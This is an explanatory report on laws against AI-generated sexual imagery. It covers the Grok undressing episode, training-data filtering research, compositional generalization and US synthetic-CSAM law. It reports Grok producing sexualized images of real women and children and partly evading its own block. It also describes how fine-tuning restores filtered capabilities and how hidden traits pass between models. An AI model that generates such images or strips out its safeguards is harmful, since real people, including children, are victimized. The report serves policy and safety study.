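# Laws on AI-generated harm: regulating training data, model capabilities or outputs

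## Where a law can attach: training data, capability or output

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description or alters an existing picture. People have used image generators to make sexual images of classmates and friends without their consent, to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and to fake scenes and speeches in election campaigns. Legislatures in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have responded with new statutes. The drafters of each statute had to choose its trigger, the fact that makes someone liable. The trigger may be the material a developer trained the program on, what the program can do, the purpose for which someone supplied it, or a particular image it produced. This choice determines who has to obey the law and what a prosecutor or regulator has to prove.

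### The Grok episode

In the last days of 2025, users of the social media platform X sent its chatbot, Grok, large numbers of requests to undress people in photographs. Elon Musk's AI company xAI makes Grok, and a sister company, X Corp., runs X. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that users asked Grok to remove the clothes of real women and children, or to show them in bikinis or sexual poses, and that Grok's account posted the results publicly.

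Grok had the technical ability before the flood began. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a set of findings under Canadian privacy law, gives the chronology. Grok could generate images from August 2024, at first with another company's model. In March 2025, xAI let users request images from the @Grok account, which replies in X's discussion threads, and about a month later it let them request edits to existing images. Grok Imagine, a new model released in July 2025, was better at preserving the face in the original photograph. On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures across X, including pictures that other people had posted. Clicking it took users to Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and download the result or post it on X.

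By December, users had been able to edit photographs of real people for about eight months. That month, the feature became easier to reach and more widely known. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about fourteen times as many.

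X restricted the feature in steps. On January 8, or January 9 by some accounts, it limited image creation to paying users. The technology site TechSpot pointed out that this stopped only free users who made requests in public replies to Grok; the desktop site and the apps still offered editing. On January 14 X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user. It also said it would block the generation of such images on X in places where they are illegal, according to a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW. Over the next week, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the separate app and website still let people make sexual content in private. Investigations had begun in several countries by then, and lawsuits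 continued into November, when Oregon and Virginia sued, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

The most quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), which estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. The center, a nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between December 29 and January 8. An AI classifier marked 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized. The classifier had scored 95% on F1, a measure that combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of relevant images it finds. To find children, the researchers ran an AI-assisted search, then checked the images by eye and counted 101 in which the person was clearly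 under 18. Scaling both counts up to the full set gives 3,002,712 sexualized images and 23,338 of children.

A random sample of that size estimates the overall share to within about one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only 101 images, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. The center's definition of a sexualized image matters more than either margin of error. It counted any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, as well as people in sexual positions. The center did not study the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not say how many of the people were real, how many had consented, or how many pictures were already sexual before Grok edited them. The estimate of three million therefore covers sexualized images whether or not the people in them consented.

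Other counts used different definitions and reached different totals. Conger and colleagues looked only for sexualized images of women. They ran two AI models over 525,000 pictures from the first week of January, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated a total of 1.8 million. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images. It also found that 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, four times the center's figure for children, but an AI model judged the ages and the images did not have to be sexualized to count.

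A legislature also has to define which images count, and its definition may well be narrower than the researchers'. The EU's 2026 ban on AI tools for intimate imagery excludes partial nudity that shows neither intimate parts nor sexual activity, according to its preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. An ordinary bikini picture of an adult, which counts toward the 3 million, therefore falls outside the ban.

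### From training data to publication

X Corp. and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate." The commissioner disagreed, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. Both positions had some basis, because different parties control the process and hold the evidence at different stages between the first training picture and the finished post.

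| Stage | Who is in control | Evidence that remains | What a law could forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The developer, or whoever compiled the dataset | Lists of sources, stored files, filtering records | Holding illegal images; gathering certain images for training |
| Training | The developer | The finished model, training logs, internal test results | Training on certain material, or without filtering it |
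| Adaptation | The developer, or anyone with a copy of the model | The adapted files and the pictures behind them, often on a private computer | Making, sharing or possessing a model adapted for a prohibited use |
| Product | The company that runs the service | Filter settings, complaints, advertising, the product's behavior under test | Supplying a tool with a prohibited purpose or ability, or without safeguards |
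| Prompt | The user | Server logs at a hosted service; possibly nothing on a home computer | Requesting a prohibited image |
| Image | The user, and the service if it keeps a copy | The file | Making or possessing it |
| Publication | The person who posts, and the platform | The post, the account, reports from viewers | Publishing it; failing to remove it |

Developers train an image model on a very large collection of captioned pictures, much of it from the public web. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, until it can turn a caption into a fitting picture. Nobody can identify the training pictures just by reading the finished weights, so an investigator has to ask for the developer's records, which the developer may not have kept.

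Adaptation is a shorter round of training on top of the first. It often yields an adapter, a small file of extra weights that specializes a model, for example to depict one person. If the developer keeps the model's weights on its own servers, it decides who may adapt the model. If it publishes them, the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer can't take it back.

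Most people use a system, which is the model together with its interface, filters and rules. Grok shows how much the two can differ, because users could reach xAI's image model in three ways. X Corp. provided a version inside X. The company xAI operated the @Grok account, whose replies in public threads were public by default, and a separate app and website, where other people saw a result only if the user shared a link. The January restrictions on the Grok account did not apply to the app or the website. At that time, a law covering "the model" would therefore have imposed different requirements on the same company than a law covering "the system".

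Safeguards also span the stages in the table, from the first row to the last. The EU preamble lists cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, screening prompts, scanning finished images, restricting uses, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. A company that hosts a model can change most of these quickly, while a person who runs an open-weight model at home can leave out any filter that runs outside the model.

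The user chooses the photograph and the words of the prompt. The resulting image is the first thing in the sequence that a victim, a police officer or a judge can look at, but one of them has to learn that it exists, which is much more likely if it is published. According to the Canadian findings, when X Corp. was asked how many harmful or non-consensual deepfakes Grok had generated, it said that by March 6, 2026 it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said that it had no reliable method of producing such a breakdown for the standalone app and website. X Corp. could count those 126 posts because people had seen and reported them, but the figure covers only removals after reports from one country and doesn't show how many deepfakes Grok generated in total.

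### Three designs, and three tests for tools

Most proposals use one of three designs. An output law applies because a particular image, video or recording exists or because someone published it. A training-data law applies because of the material used to train or adapt a model. A capability law targets the tool and can apply before anyone has made a harmful image.

Tool laws are hard to draft because the useful ability and the harmful one are often the same. Software that can realistically change what a person in a photograph is wearing is useful to both a clothing shop with a virtual fitting room and a harasser. A legislature that wants to ban the harassment tool but keep the fitting room has to define what makes a tool unlawful, and there are three common ways to do so.

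A purpose test bans a tool that someone made, adapted or supplied for a prohibited use. It suits nudification tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a realistic nude or sexual image. Some are openly advertised for this use. Testimony in the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites advertisements with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want." Grok is a harder case because it is a general assistant and, according to the same brief, xAI's own rules forbid users to nudify real people. Yet Grok's output far exceeded that of sites devoted to the purpose. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, as Conger and colleagues note, though videos and Grok's bikini pictures are not directly comparable.

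A capability test bans a tool if it can produce the prohibited result, whatever its maker intended. Minnesota adopted such a test in 2026, and its attorney general describes the statute as governing "whether a technical tool can have a certain feature." The regulator does not have to establish the maker's purpose, but a maker with an innocent purpose is as exposed to liability as one with a bad purpose. The test's reach also depends on whether "can" covers a tool that produces the result only rarely, or only for a determined user.

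A safeguard test bans a capable tool only if it lacks adequate measures to prevent the prohibited result. This spares developers who have taken real precautions, but a company and a regulator can disagree in good faith for a long time about which measures are adequate. The EU's new ban combines this test with a purpose test.

### Rules that catch too much or too little

A speed limit illustrates the strengths and weaknesses of any of these triggers. Its aim is to prevent dangerous driving, but it restricts speed because speed is easier to measure than danger. A careful driver who does 40 in a 30 zone on an empty road breaks the law without endangering anyone, so the rule is over-inclusive, meaning that it catches harmless cases. It is also under-inclusive, meaning that it misses harmful cases, such as a driver who does 28 past a school in thick fog. A legal order to drive safely would fit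 the aim much better, but drivers could dispute every ticket. A test based on capability alone is more like the speed limit, and a safeguard test is more like the order to drive safely.

How much conduct a rule covers also depends on the state of mind it requires, which can matter as much as the trigger. Knowledge means that the person knew the relevant fact, for instance that the woman in the picture is real and has not agreed to it. Intent means that the person acted to bring about a particular result, such as humiliating her. Under strict liability, which usually applies to speeding, the prosecutor has to prove only what happened, whatever the person knew or wanted. X Corp. and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they became aware on December 28 that Grok was generating non-consensual sexual imagery. Under a rule that requires actual knowledge of such use, the companies could argue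 that nothing before that date counts against them, whereas under strict liability the date would be irrelevant.

Three questions make it possible to compare designs that otherwise have little in common.

Some harmful conduct will fall outside a law's definition, as the leotard pictures fell outside X's block on bikinis, and some will move to a place the law doesn't reach, such as a private app or a home computer. Closing those gaps usually means restricting more harmless uses, so lawmakers have to weigh the harm a law misses against the harmless uses it catches.

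Where a law attaches affects who can prove a breach. A victim may have the published image without knowing how someone made it, while the developer has the training records and little reason to volunteer them. If proving a breach depends on facts that only the accused can see, the law needs to provide a way to obtain them, such as a duty to keep records or a power to inspect.

Image models can combine concepts they learned separately into something absent from their training data, an ability researchers call compositional generalization. A developer might therefore comply fully with a rule about training images and still release a model that produces what the legislature meant to prevent.

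## How image models produce things they were never shown

Suppose a legislature tried to stop image generators from drawing a cat eating sushi with chopsticks by forbidding developers to train on pictures of that scene. If a developer deleted every picture of a cat eating sushi but kept the ordinary pictures of cats and of sushi, the finished model could probably still draw the scene. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) gives this prompt as an example of something existing models draw convincingly although it was probably not in their training data. Outsiders cannot be certain because they do not know what is in the large models' training sets.

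The images that legislatures want to prevent are also combinations. A sexual deepfake joins a real person's face to a naked body, and an election deepfake joins a candidate to an event that never happened. Whether a rule about training data can prevent these images depends on how models learn the parts and how well they combine them.

### How a model learns what a cat is

Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. To train one, a developer takes a captioned picture, adds random noise to it, and has the model estimate the noise, using the caption as a clue. After each round of estimates, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to improve later estimates, and repeats this for millions of pictures at many levels of noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's prompt, until a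 clean picture remains.

An image model can use the caption "a cat asleep on a sofa" only if it has learned what cats look like, and that knowledge also helps it with a cat in the snow or in a cardboard box. Because "cat" appears with so many other words, training favors a representation of cats that does not depend on sofas or snow. The model learns about chopsticks in the same way, mostly from pictures of people. A prompt for a cat with chopsticks requires compositional generalization, which means combining familiar concepts in a new way.

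Image models are better at producing some unseen combinations than others. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in new colors but had trouble with pandas. It changed the background or the lighting instead of the animal, probably because its training data lacked pandas in different colors. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a leading model that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. If the training images show only red strawberries and the captions do not mention the color, a model can learn that being red is part of being a strawberry.

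### When the ability to combine appears

Researchers can't settle much with commercial models, because they can't inspect the training data. Instead, they train small models on artificial pictures, where they control every combination of attributes. Okawa and colleagues used circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, which makes eight combinations. They trained a model on four and tracked its attempts at the rest. The model first learned the four in its training data, then the new ones that differed from them in a single attribute. The small blue triangle, which differed in two, came last and appeared rather suddenly, after about 40 passes through the data.

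The ability to combine skills appears suddenly because the probabilities of having each skill multiply. An image of a small blue triangle is correct only if the size, color and shape are all correct. In a simplified account by Okawa and colleagues, a model learns each component skill with probability p at every training step and never loses it. After t steps, it has any given skill with probability 1 − (1 − p)^t, and all n skills with probability (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. When each of three skills is 50% likely, all three together are only 12.5% likely. At 90% each, all three are 73% likely. A developer who tests for a forbidden combination partway through training may therefore find nothing, even though the model has learned nearly all the component skills.

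A model can also have an ability before ordinary prompts reveal it. Park and colleagues trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With ordinary prompts, some training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. With other forms of elicitation (getting a model to show a capability it has), the runs succeeded consistently from about 6,000 steps. In a test on photographs of faces, ordinary prompts for a woman in a hat, a combination missing from the training data, still failed after two million steps, but the researchers could produce the image by other means. The same weights can thus fail for an ordinary user and succeed for an expert, which complicates any law based on what a model "can" do.

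Later work has examined when combination succeeds. Bradley trained several models on scenes with one to three objects, then asked them to draw more. The models shared an architecture and a set of training pictures, and differed only in how the labels described the objects' positions. One model could draw up to seven objects, while another could draw no more than three. In the successful model, each region of the picture depended mainly on nearby pixels and on the instruction for that region. When Bradley built this structure into the designs that had failed, they could draw up to nine objects. An inspector could not have told from a complete list of the training pictures which of these models could draw seven objects.

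Two more papers support the view that design matters and that models store reusable parts. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) reports striking differences between families of image generators, and weaker results when the training labels carried less information. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) presents evidence, from colored digits and photographs of faces, that trained diffusion models contain concept prototypes that a user can combine in ways the model was never shown. Its method works only if the model has already learned the individual parts.

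In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, the most recent of these experiments, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much variety a model needs. They gave every model about 15,000 pictures of colored shapes but varied how many colors each shape appeared in. With two colors per shape, on average, the models drew about 40% of the unseen color-shape pairings correctly. With six or more, they drew all of them correctly. Extra pictures of the same pairings did not consistently help. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) also found that variety matters more than the number of pictures for models that analyze pictures.

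The models did much worse outside the range of their training. After training on pictures of two to seven circles, they drew the right number only about half the time when asked for none, one, eight or nine. They never combined shape and number well, even inside the range. Artificial shapes also differ greatly from photographs, and Sethi and colleagues leave open how far their results carry over. Still, the pattern is relevant to what a filter has to remove. Deleting every picture of a cat eating sushi leaves one empty cell in a well-filled grid of combinations, which is the kind of gap these models filled best, while deleting every picture of a cat removes a whole row.

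### Deleting the pictures or deleting the concept

US federal authorities define CSAM as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. A large collection of pictures from the web may contain plenty of examples of each element separately, in ordinary photographs of children and in lawful adult pornography. If a developer removes only the illegal images, both elements remain in the training data, and a model may still be able to combine them.

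*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an image model still produces unsafe pictures after a developer removes only the unsafe pictures from its training data. The researchers trained the same model on collections in which 0%, 1.2%, 5% or 9.6% of the pictures were unsafe, a category that covered violence, weapons, hate and self-harm as well as sexual content. They then generated 10,000 pictures with each model, using prompts of which nine in ten were meant to elicit unsafe content. An automatic classifier judged 26.4% of the pictures unsafe from the model trained on the 9.6% collection, and 16.6% from the model trained on no unsafe pictures. With harmless prompts, the rate was about 1% for every model.

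A model trained on the original collection, in which 1.2% of the pictures were unsafe, produced unsafe output 20.6% of the time. Cleaning the data was clearly worth doing, because it cut that rate by about a fifth without lowering quality on three standard measures, but most of the unsafe output remained. To check whether the first classifier had missed too many unsafe pictures, Friedrich and colleagues removed everything that any of four classifiers flagged. The rate fell only to 13.6%. When they trained on real web photographs instead of AI-generated pictures, it was 23.1% even after filtering. They attribute the remaining unsafe output to the model's ability to combine concepts it has learned.

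Concept filtering goes further and removes all examples of a concept the developer chooses, including lawful ones, so that the model cannot depict it. Removing every person would work, since Nichol and colleagues trained a model that way and could not get it to draw people, but few customers would want that model. Sexual content is a more obvious target but hard to define. Stability AI trained its Stable Diffusion 2.x models on data without the pictures that had the highest automatic scores for explicitness, and researchers could still get sexual images out of them. Children are easier to define, by age. The nonprofits Thorn and All Tech is Human recommend removing pictures of children from any collection that includes adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

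### What happened when researchers filtered out children

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this recommendation in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They first examined whether a developer can find all the pictures of children. They compared more than 20 automatic methods, which included estimating ages from faces, questioning a general vision model, and searching captions for words such as "toddler". On about 10,000 hand-labeled pictures of people, the best method, which used both picture and caption, found 93.9% of the pictures with a child in them. It also flagged 35% of the pictures without one, which a developer would remove unnecessarily.

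Even a 6% miss rate leaves many pictures of children in the training data, because the collections are enormous. If 5% of a billion pictures show children, there are 50 million such pictures, and a filter that misses 6% of them leaves 3 million in. People could in principle check the pictures by hand, but very few companies could afford it.

The researchers then trained models from scratch on two public collections, CC3M and LAION-Face. For each collection, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on the filtered set, keeping everything else as similar as possible. They could not test for CSAM itself, for legal and ethical reasons, so they used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in. They filtered out the concept "child" and kept glasses, which represented sexual conduct. Human raters judged whether each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses and how old the child looked.

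| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of pictures the filter removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Estimated pictures of children left | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Their share of what remained | about 0.6% | about 2.1% |
| Prompts for a 95% chance of at least one success after filtering | at most 12 | at most 9 |
| Average apparent age without filtering | 7.6 | 7.4 |
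| Average apparent age with filtering | 15.0 | 15.4 |

Filtering made it harder to produce a picture of a child in glasses, and raters were much less confident that a given picture from a filtered model showed one. But more than one prompt in five still worked. A user therefore needed at most 12 prompts to be nearly sure of a success, which would not deter a motivated offender.

The change in age was larger. After the researchers adjusted for style and quality, children in images from filtered models looked at least six years older than those in images from unfiltered models. Someone who looks 15 is still a child under an age limit of 18, so the shift would not take an image outside a ban on CSAM. But it suggests that filtering made images of young children harder to obtain, which matters where penalties depend on the child's age.

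Creţu and colleagues also simulated a perfect filter by asking an existing model for Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training had ended. No prompt produced it, so complete removal can stop someone who can only write prompts. But when the researchers could also change a model's weights, a modest amount of further training restored much or all of what filtering had removed, even in the perfect case. They conclude that child filtering gives limited protection to closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, and none to open-weight models.

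The filter also worsened the models' depictions of harmless subjects that often appear alongside children. One filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most of the playground pictures in its collection had children in them. Both filtered models drew older-looking women when asked for a "mother." For both "mother" and "woman," one of them also tended to produce paintings and other stylized pictures, while the unfiltered model produced photographs. A less strict filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems and created others. Overall quality scores barely changed, so a regulator who looked only at those would have missed the damage.

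The experiment's main weakness is its use of a child in glasses as a stand-in, which is a simpler picture than the material the law is concerned with. The researchers acknowledge that a model's abilities may differ between the two. They also tested filtering alone, whereas a company that hosts a model can also check prompts and finished pictures.

The effect of filtering at commercial scale is less certain. Creţu and colleagues expect it to do worse there, since more pictures of children would remain in a bigger collection and a bigger model generalizes better. They point out that the model trained on the larger collection needed fewer prompts. But that collection also had a higher proportion of children left in it, and Friedrich and colleagues found that, for unsafe pictures in general, the proportion mattered and the absolute number did not. In the billion-picture example, the 3 million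 missed pictures are only about 0.3% of the collection, a smaller share than in either experiment. The two studies measured different things, so this doesn't show that filtering would work better at scale.

A filter does not have to be perfect if the concept is rare enough. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimates that image models needed 200 to 600 pictures of a particular face or artistic style to imitate it. Okawa and colleagues found similar thresholds in their experiments with shapes, and suggested that developers need only keep the number of pictures of a harmful concept below its threshold. That could work for one private individual who appears in a few dozen pictures. It is unlikely to work for children as a group, because some 9,800 pictures in the smaller of the two collections were still enough.

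### Where filtering has worked

Filtering has worked best in language models, where researchers have tried to remove specialist knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their stronger filter removed between 8% and 9% of all documents. The filtered models did much worse on test questions about the removed subject and no worse on unrelated ones. They also withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining as models with safeguards added after training.

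Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless test subject and filtered individual tokens (words or fragments of words) rather than whole documents. They worked at this small scale because GPT-2, a model Radford and colleagues had trained earlier, picked up basic French from a few stray phrases in English documents. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The filtered model scored at about chance level on two medical exams. The effect grew with model size and, given enough training, persisted despite a good deal of mislabeling.

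Two studies from late 2026 differ on how long the effect lasts. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training data and also actively suppressed the unwanted knowledge during training. A model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Removing viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, especially the larger models, but later training on the missing material reversed the loss with modest effort. O'Brien and colleagues argue that for truly dangerous subjects, the obstacle may be finding good material for retraining. Ordinary photographs of children or of adults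 are easy to obtain. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defenses available for open-weight models, but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

These results seem to conflict with the image experiments. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar discrepancy among language models, where filters aimed at toxic text had given much weaker protection than their own filter. They hypothesize that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, and fails on general tendencies that a model can show without any precise knowledge. The exact ratio of vinegar to rice in a sushi recipe is precise knowledge, and a model that has never seen it cannot work it out from pictures of cats, chopsticks and bowls of rice. But the model could still draw a cat eating sushi, because everything it needs for that is spread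 across millions of other pictures.

If this is right, the dividing line depends on whether the remaining data contain the parts, not on whether the model produces text or images. Prompts could not produce Sprigatito because no combination of familiar parts gave the right creature, and in that respect it resembled the missing recipe. CSAM and sexual deepfakes of adults are different because their parts are common and mostly lawful. However, the hypothesis came from work on language, and nobody has yet tested it directly on image models.

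O'Brien and colleagues found another weakness in their filtered language models, which could still use the missing facts when someone supplied them in the prompt. Similarly, a user who asks an image editor to undress a classmate supplies the classmate's photograph, as Grok's users did with pictures they found on X. Removing every picture of that person from the training data would make no difference.

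### Traits that pass through unrelated data

So far, anyone who searched the training data for cats and for sushi separately could have found the parts of the forbidden picture. Experiments on "subliminal learning" suggest that such a search may not always work. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original finding, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told one language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. Then they trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone, with no mention of cats. The student sometimes took on the obsession, and could give answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

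Researchers have reproduced the effect in several language models, but it does not always appear, and its cause is disputed. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a common technique that trains an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect results from one way of adapting models and is not a general property of training data.

The experiments concern preferences in language models, and they don't show that an image model could learn to draw a cat from pictures without cats. Hidden transfer also seems an unlikely explanation for the unsafe pictures that Friedrich and colleagues could not eliminate by filtering. Their main training set consisted of AI-generated pictures, where such traits would be expected, yet the rate of unsafe pictures was higher when they trained on real photographs. The finding matters more to a developer that trains one model on another's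 output. An inspector could read all of the student model's training data and see only numbers, so a rule based on what the data depict would not prevent the transfer.

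## Laws against making or possessing a synthetic sexual image

A developer who filters training pictures cannot be sure what the finished model will combine. An output law avoids this problem because it applies to the picture, whatever the model was trained on. Legislatures first wrote such laws for photographs and had extended them to computer graphics by the early 2000s, long before people could run an image generator at home. Prosecutors now apply much of the same wording to generated images.

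To convict someone of making or possessing a sexual image, a prosecutor has to prove that there is a depiction and that its content is of the prohibited kind. Many statutes also require the picture to be realistic enough to pass for a photograph, which excludes cartoons. The picture must show either an identifiable person or someone who appears to be a child. If it shows an adult, the prosecutor usually has to prove that the person did not consent, but consent is generally irrelevant for a child. The prosecutor must also prove the accused's state of mind, such as knowledge or intent.

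### Two federal provisions in the United States

Synthetic CSAM can fall under two provisions of the US federal criminal code. Section 2256, one of the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* provisions, defines what federal law still calls child pornography. Under subsection (8), a depiction of sexually explicit conduct qualifies in any of three situations:

- (A) A real minor took part in the production.
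- (B) The image is digital and "is, or is indistinguishable from," an image of a minor.
- (C) Someone created or altered the image so that an identifiable minor appears to take part.

An image is indistinguishable if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor. Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings do not count. An identifiable minor is someone recognizable as an actual person by their face or another feature, such as a birthmark. The person must have been under 18 either when the image was made or in a picture used to make it. The prosecutor does not have to prove who the person is.

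A separate section, the U.S. Code's *Certain activities relating to material constituting or containing child pornography*, makes it a crime to knowingly send, receive or possess such material, so someone who does not know that a file is on their computer is not guilty of possessing it. The accused has a defense if they can prove that nobody used an actual minor to produce the image. Congress excluded paragraph (C) from that defense, so a person who puts a real child's face into a sexual scene cannot use it even if the rest of the picture is artificial.

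Section 1466A of the U.S. Code, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, covers a depiction "of any kind", including a drawing or a cartoon, even if it is unrealistic or the minor does not exist. The image must be obscene, although for a shorter list of graphic acts it need only lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The section treats possessing such an image as a separate offense from producing, distributing or receiving it. Someone charged with possession has a defense if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police.

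### The constitutional line

Congress uses both realism and obscenity as tests because the First Amendment's protection of speech limits what it can ban. The Supreme Court set those limits in four cases, which Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a copy of an appeal ruling, describes in detail.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home, even though the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's house. The state may still punish selling obscene material, importing it or sending it across state lines. Under the test the court settled a few years later, a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious value.

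In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban CSAM whether or not it is obscene. The court based this on harm to the children in the pictures. Making the pictures involves abuse, their circulation prolongs the harm, and sales give people a motive to make more. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the court also let states punish possession at home, relying on the same interest in protecting victims.

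In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated images. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The reasoning in *Ferber* depended on a child having been harmed in production, and no child is harmed in producing an entirely artificial image. The government also could not defend the ban as an obscenity law, because it applied whether or not an image was obscene. The court left in place a separate rule, now paragraph (C), against altering innocent pictures of real children, which it considered closer to *Ferber*.

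Congress responded in 2003 by replacing "appears to be" with "indistinguishable" in paragraph (B) and by passing section 1466A, which has an obscenity requirement. The new paragraph (B) still covers some images that are not obscene and show no real child, so prosecutors who use it in cases involving an invented child should expect the argument that succeeded in 2002. Section 1466A is less vulnerable to that argument. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether the children are real or fictional. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), asked the Supreme Court to review the case and described the image as a hand-drawn cartoon that involved no "real looking person."

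### The Anderegg appeal

Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, is accused of using Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children. The investigation began in October 2023, when Meta reported an Instagram account that had sent such images to a minor. Prosecutors concede that the images show no actual child. They charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and separately with transferring obscene material to someone under 16.

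The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and the government appealed. The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on August 25, 2026. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) wrote that *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition* controlled the case, although the court had "some concerns about the lines these cases draw." The other three charges against Anderegg are still pending.

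The government first argued that the case differed from *Stanley* because section 1466A requires a link to interstate commerce, which it planned to prove by showing that the laptop had crossed state lines and that Anderegg had downloaded the software from the internet. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material about adults, but the judges found that the 1969 decision had depended on the films being in a private home rather than on who appeared in them.

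The Seventh Circuit then considered whether protecting children could justify an exception, as it had in *Osborne*. The government offered four reasons, but the court found that the Supreme Court had rejected each in 2002.

| The government's reason for a ban | The Supreme Court's answer in 2002 | The Seventh Circuit's comment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders can use the images to groom children | The government cannot ban speech for adults because children might see it | Realistic images may be more dangerous than the examples of 2002, but the argument has not changed |
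| The images encourage or normalize abuse | A tendency to encourage crime is not enough without a much stronger, more direct connection | The government restated its old arguments instead of offering more support |
| A ban would shrink the market for real CSAM | This is implausible, since people who could sell artificial images would have less reason to risk abusing a child | The 2002 answer still applies |
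| Investigators cannot tell artificial images from real ones | The government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech | The problem is growing, but the argument is the same |

The government has its clearest opening in the second row, because evidence of a stronger connection could change the answer. The judges looked for such evidence themselves and found it inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of people convicted of possessing CSAM had also engaged in aggravating conduct, before or during the offense. But the commission had reported in 2012 that, according to most research, viewing such material does not by itself cause people to commit sex offenses. Neither finding was specifically about artificial images.

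Over time, the defense's position has weakened most on whether real images can be told apart from synthetic ones. In 2002 Justice Thomas wrote that the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some lawful images if technology made it impossible to prove that the unlawful ones were real. Lee, joined by one of the other two judges, quoted this in a concurring opinion and asked the Supreme Court for guidance. Calvert (2026) also argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

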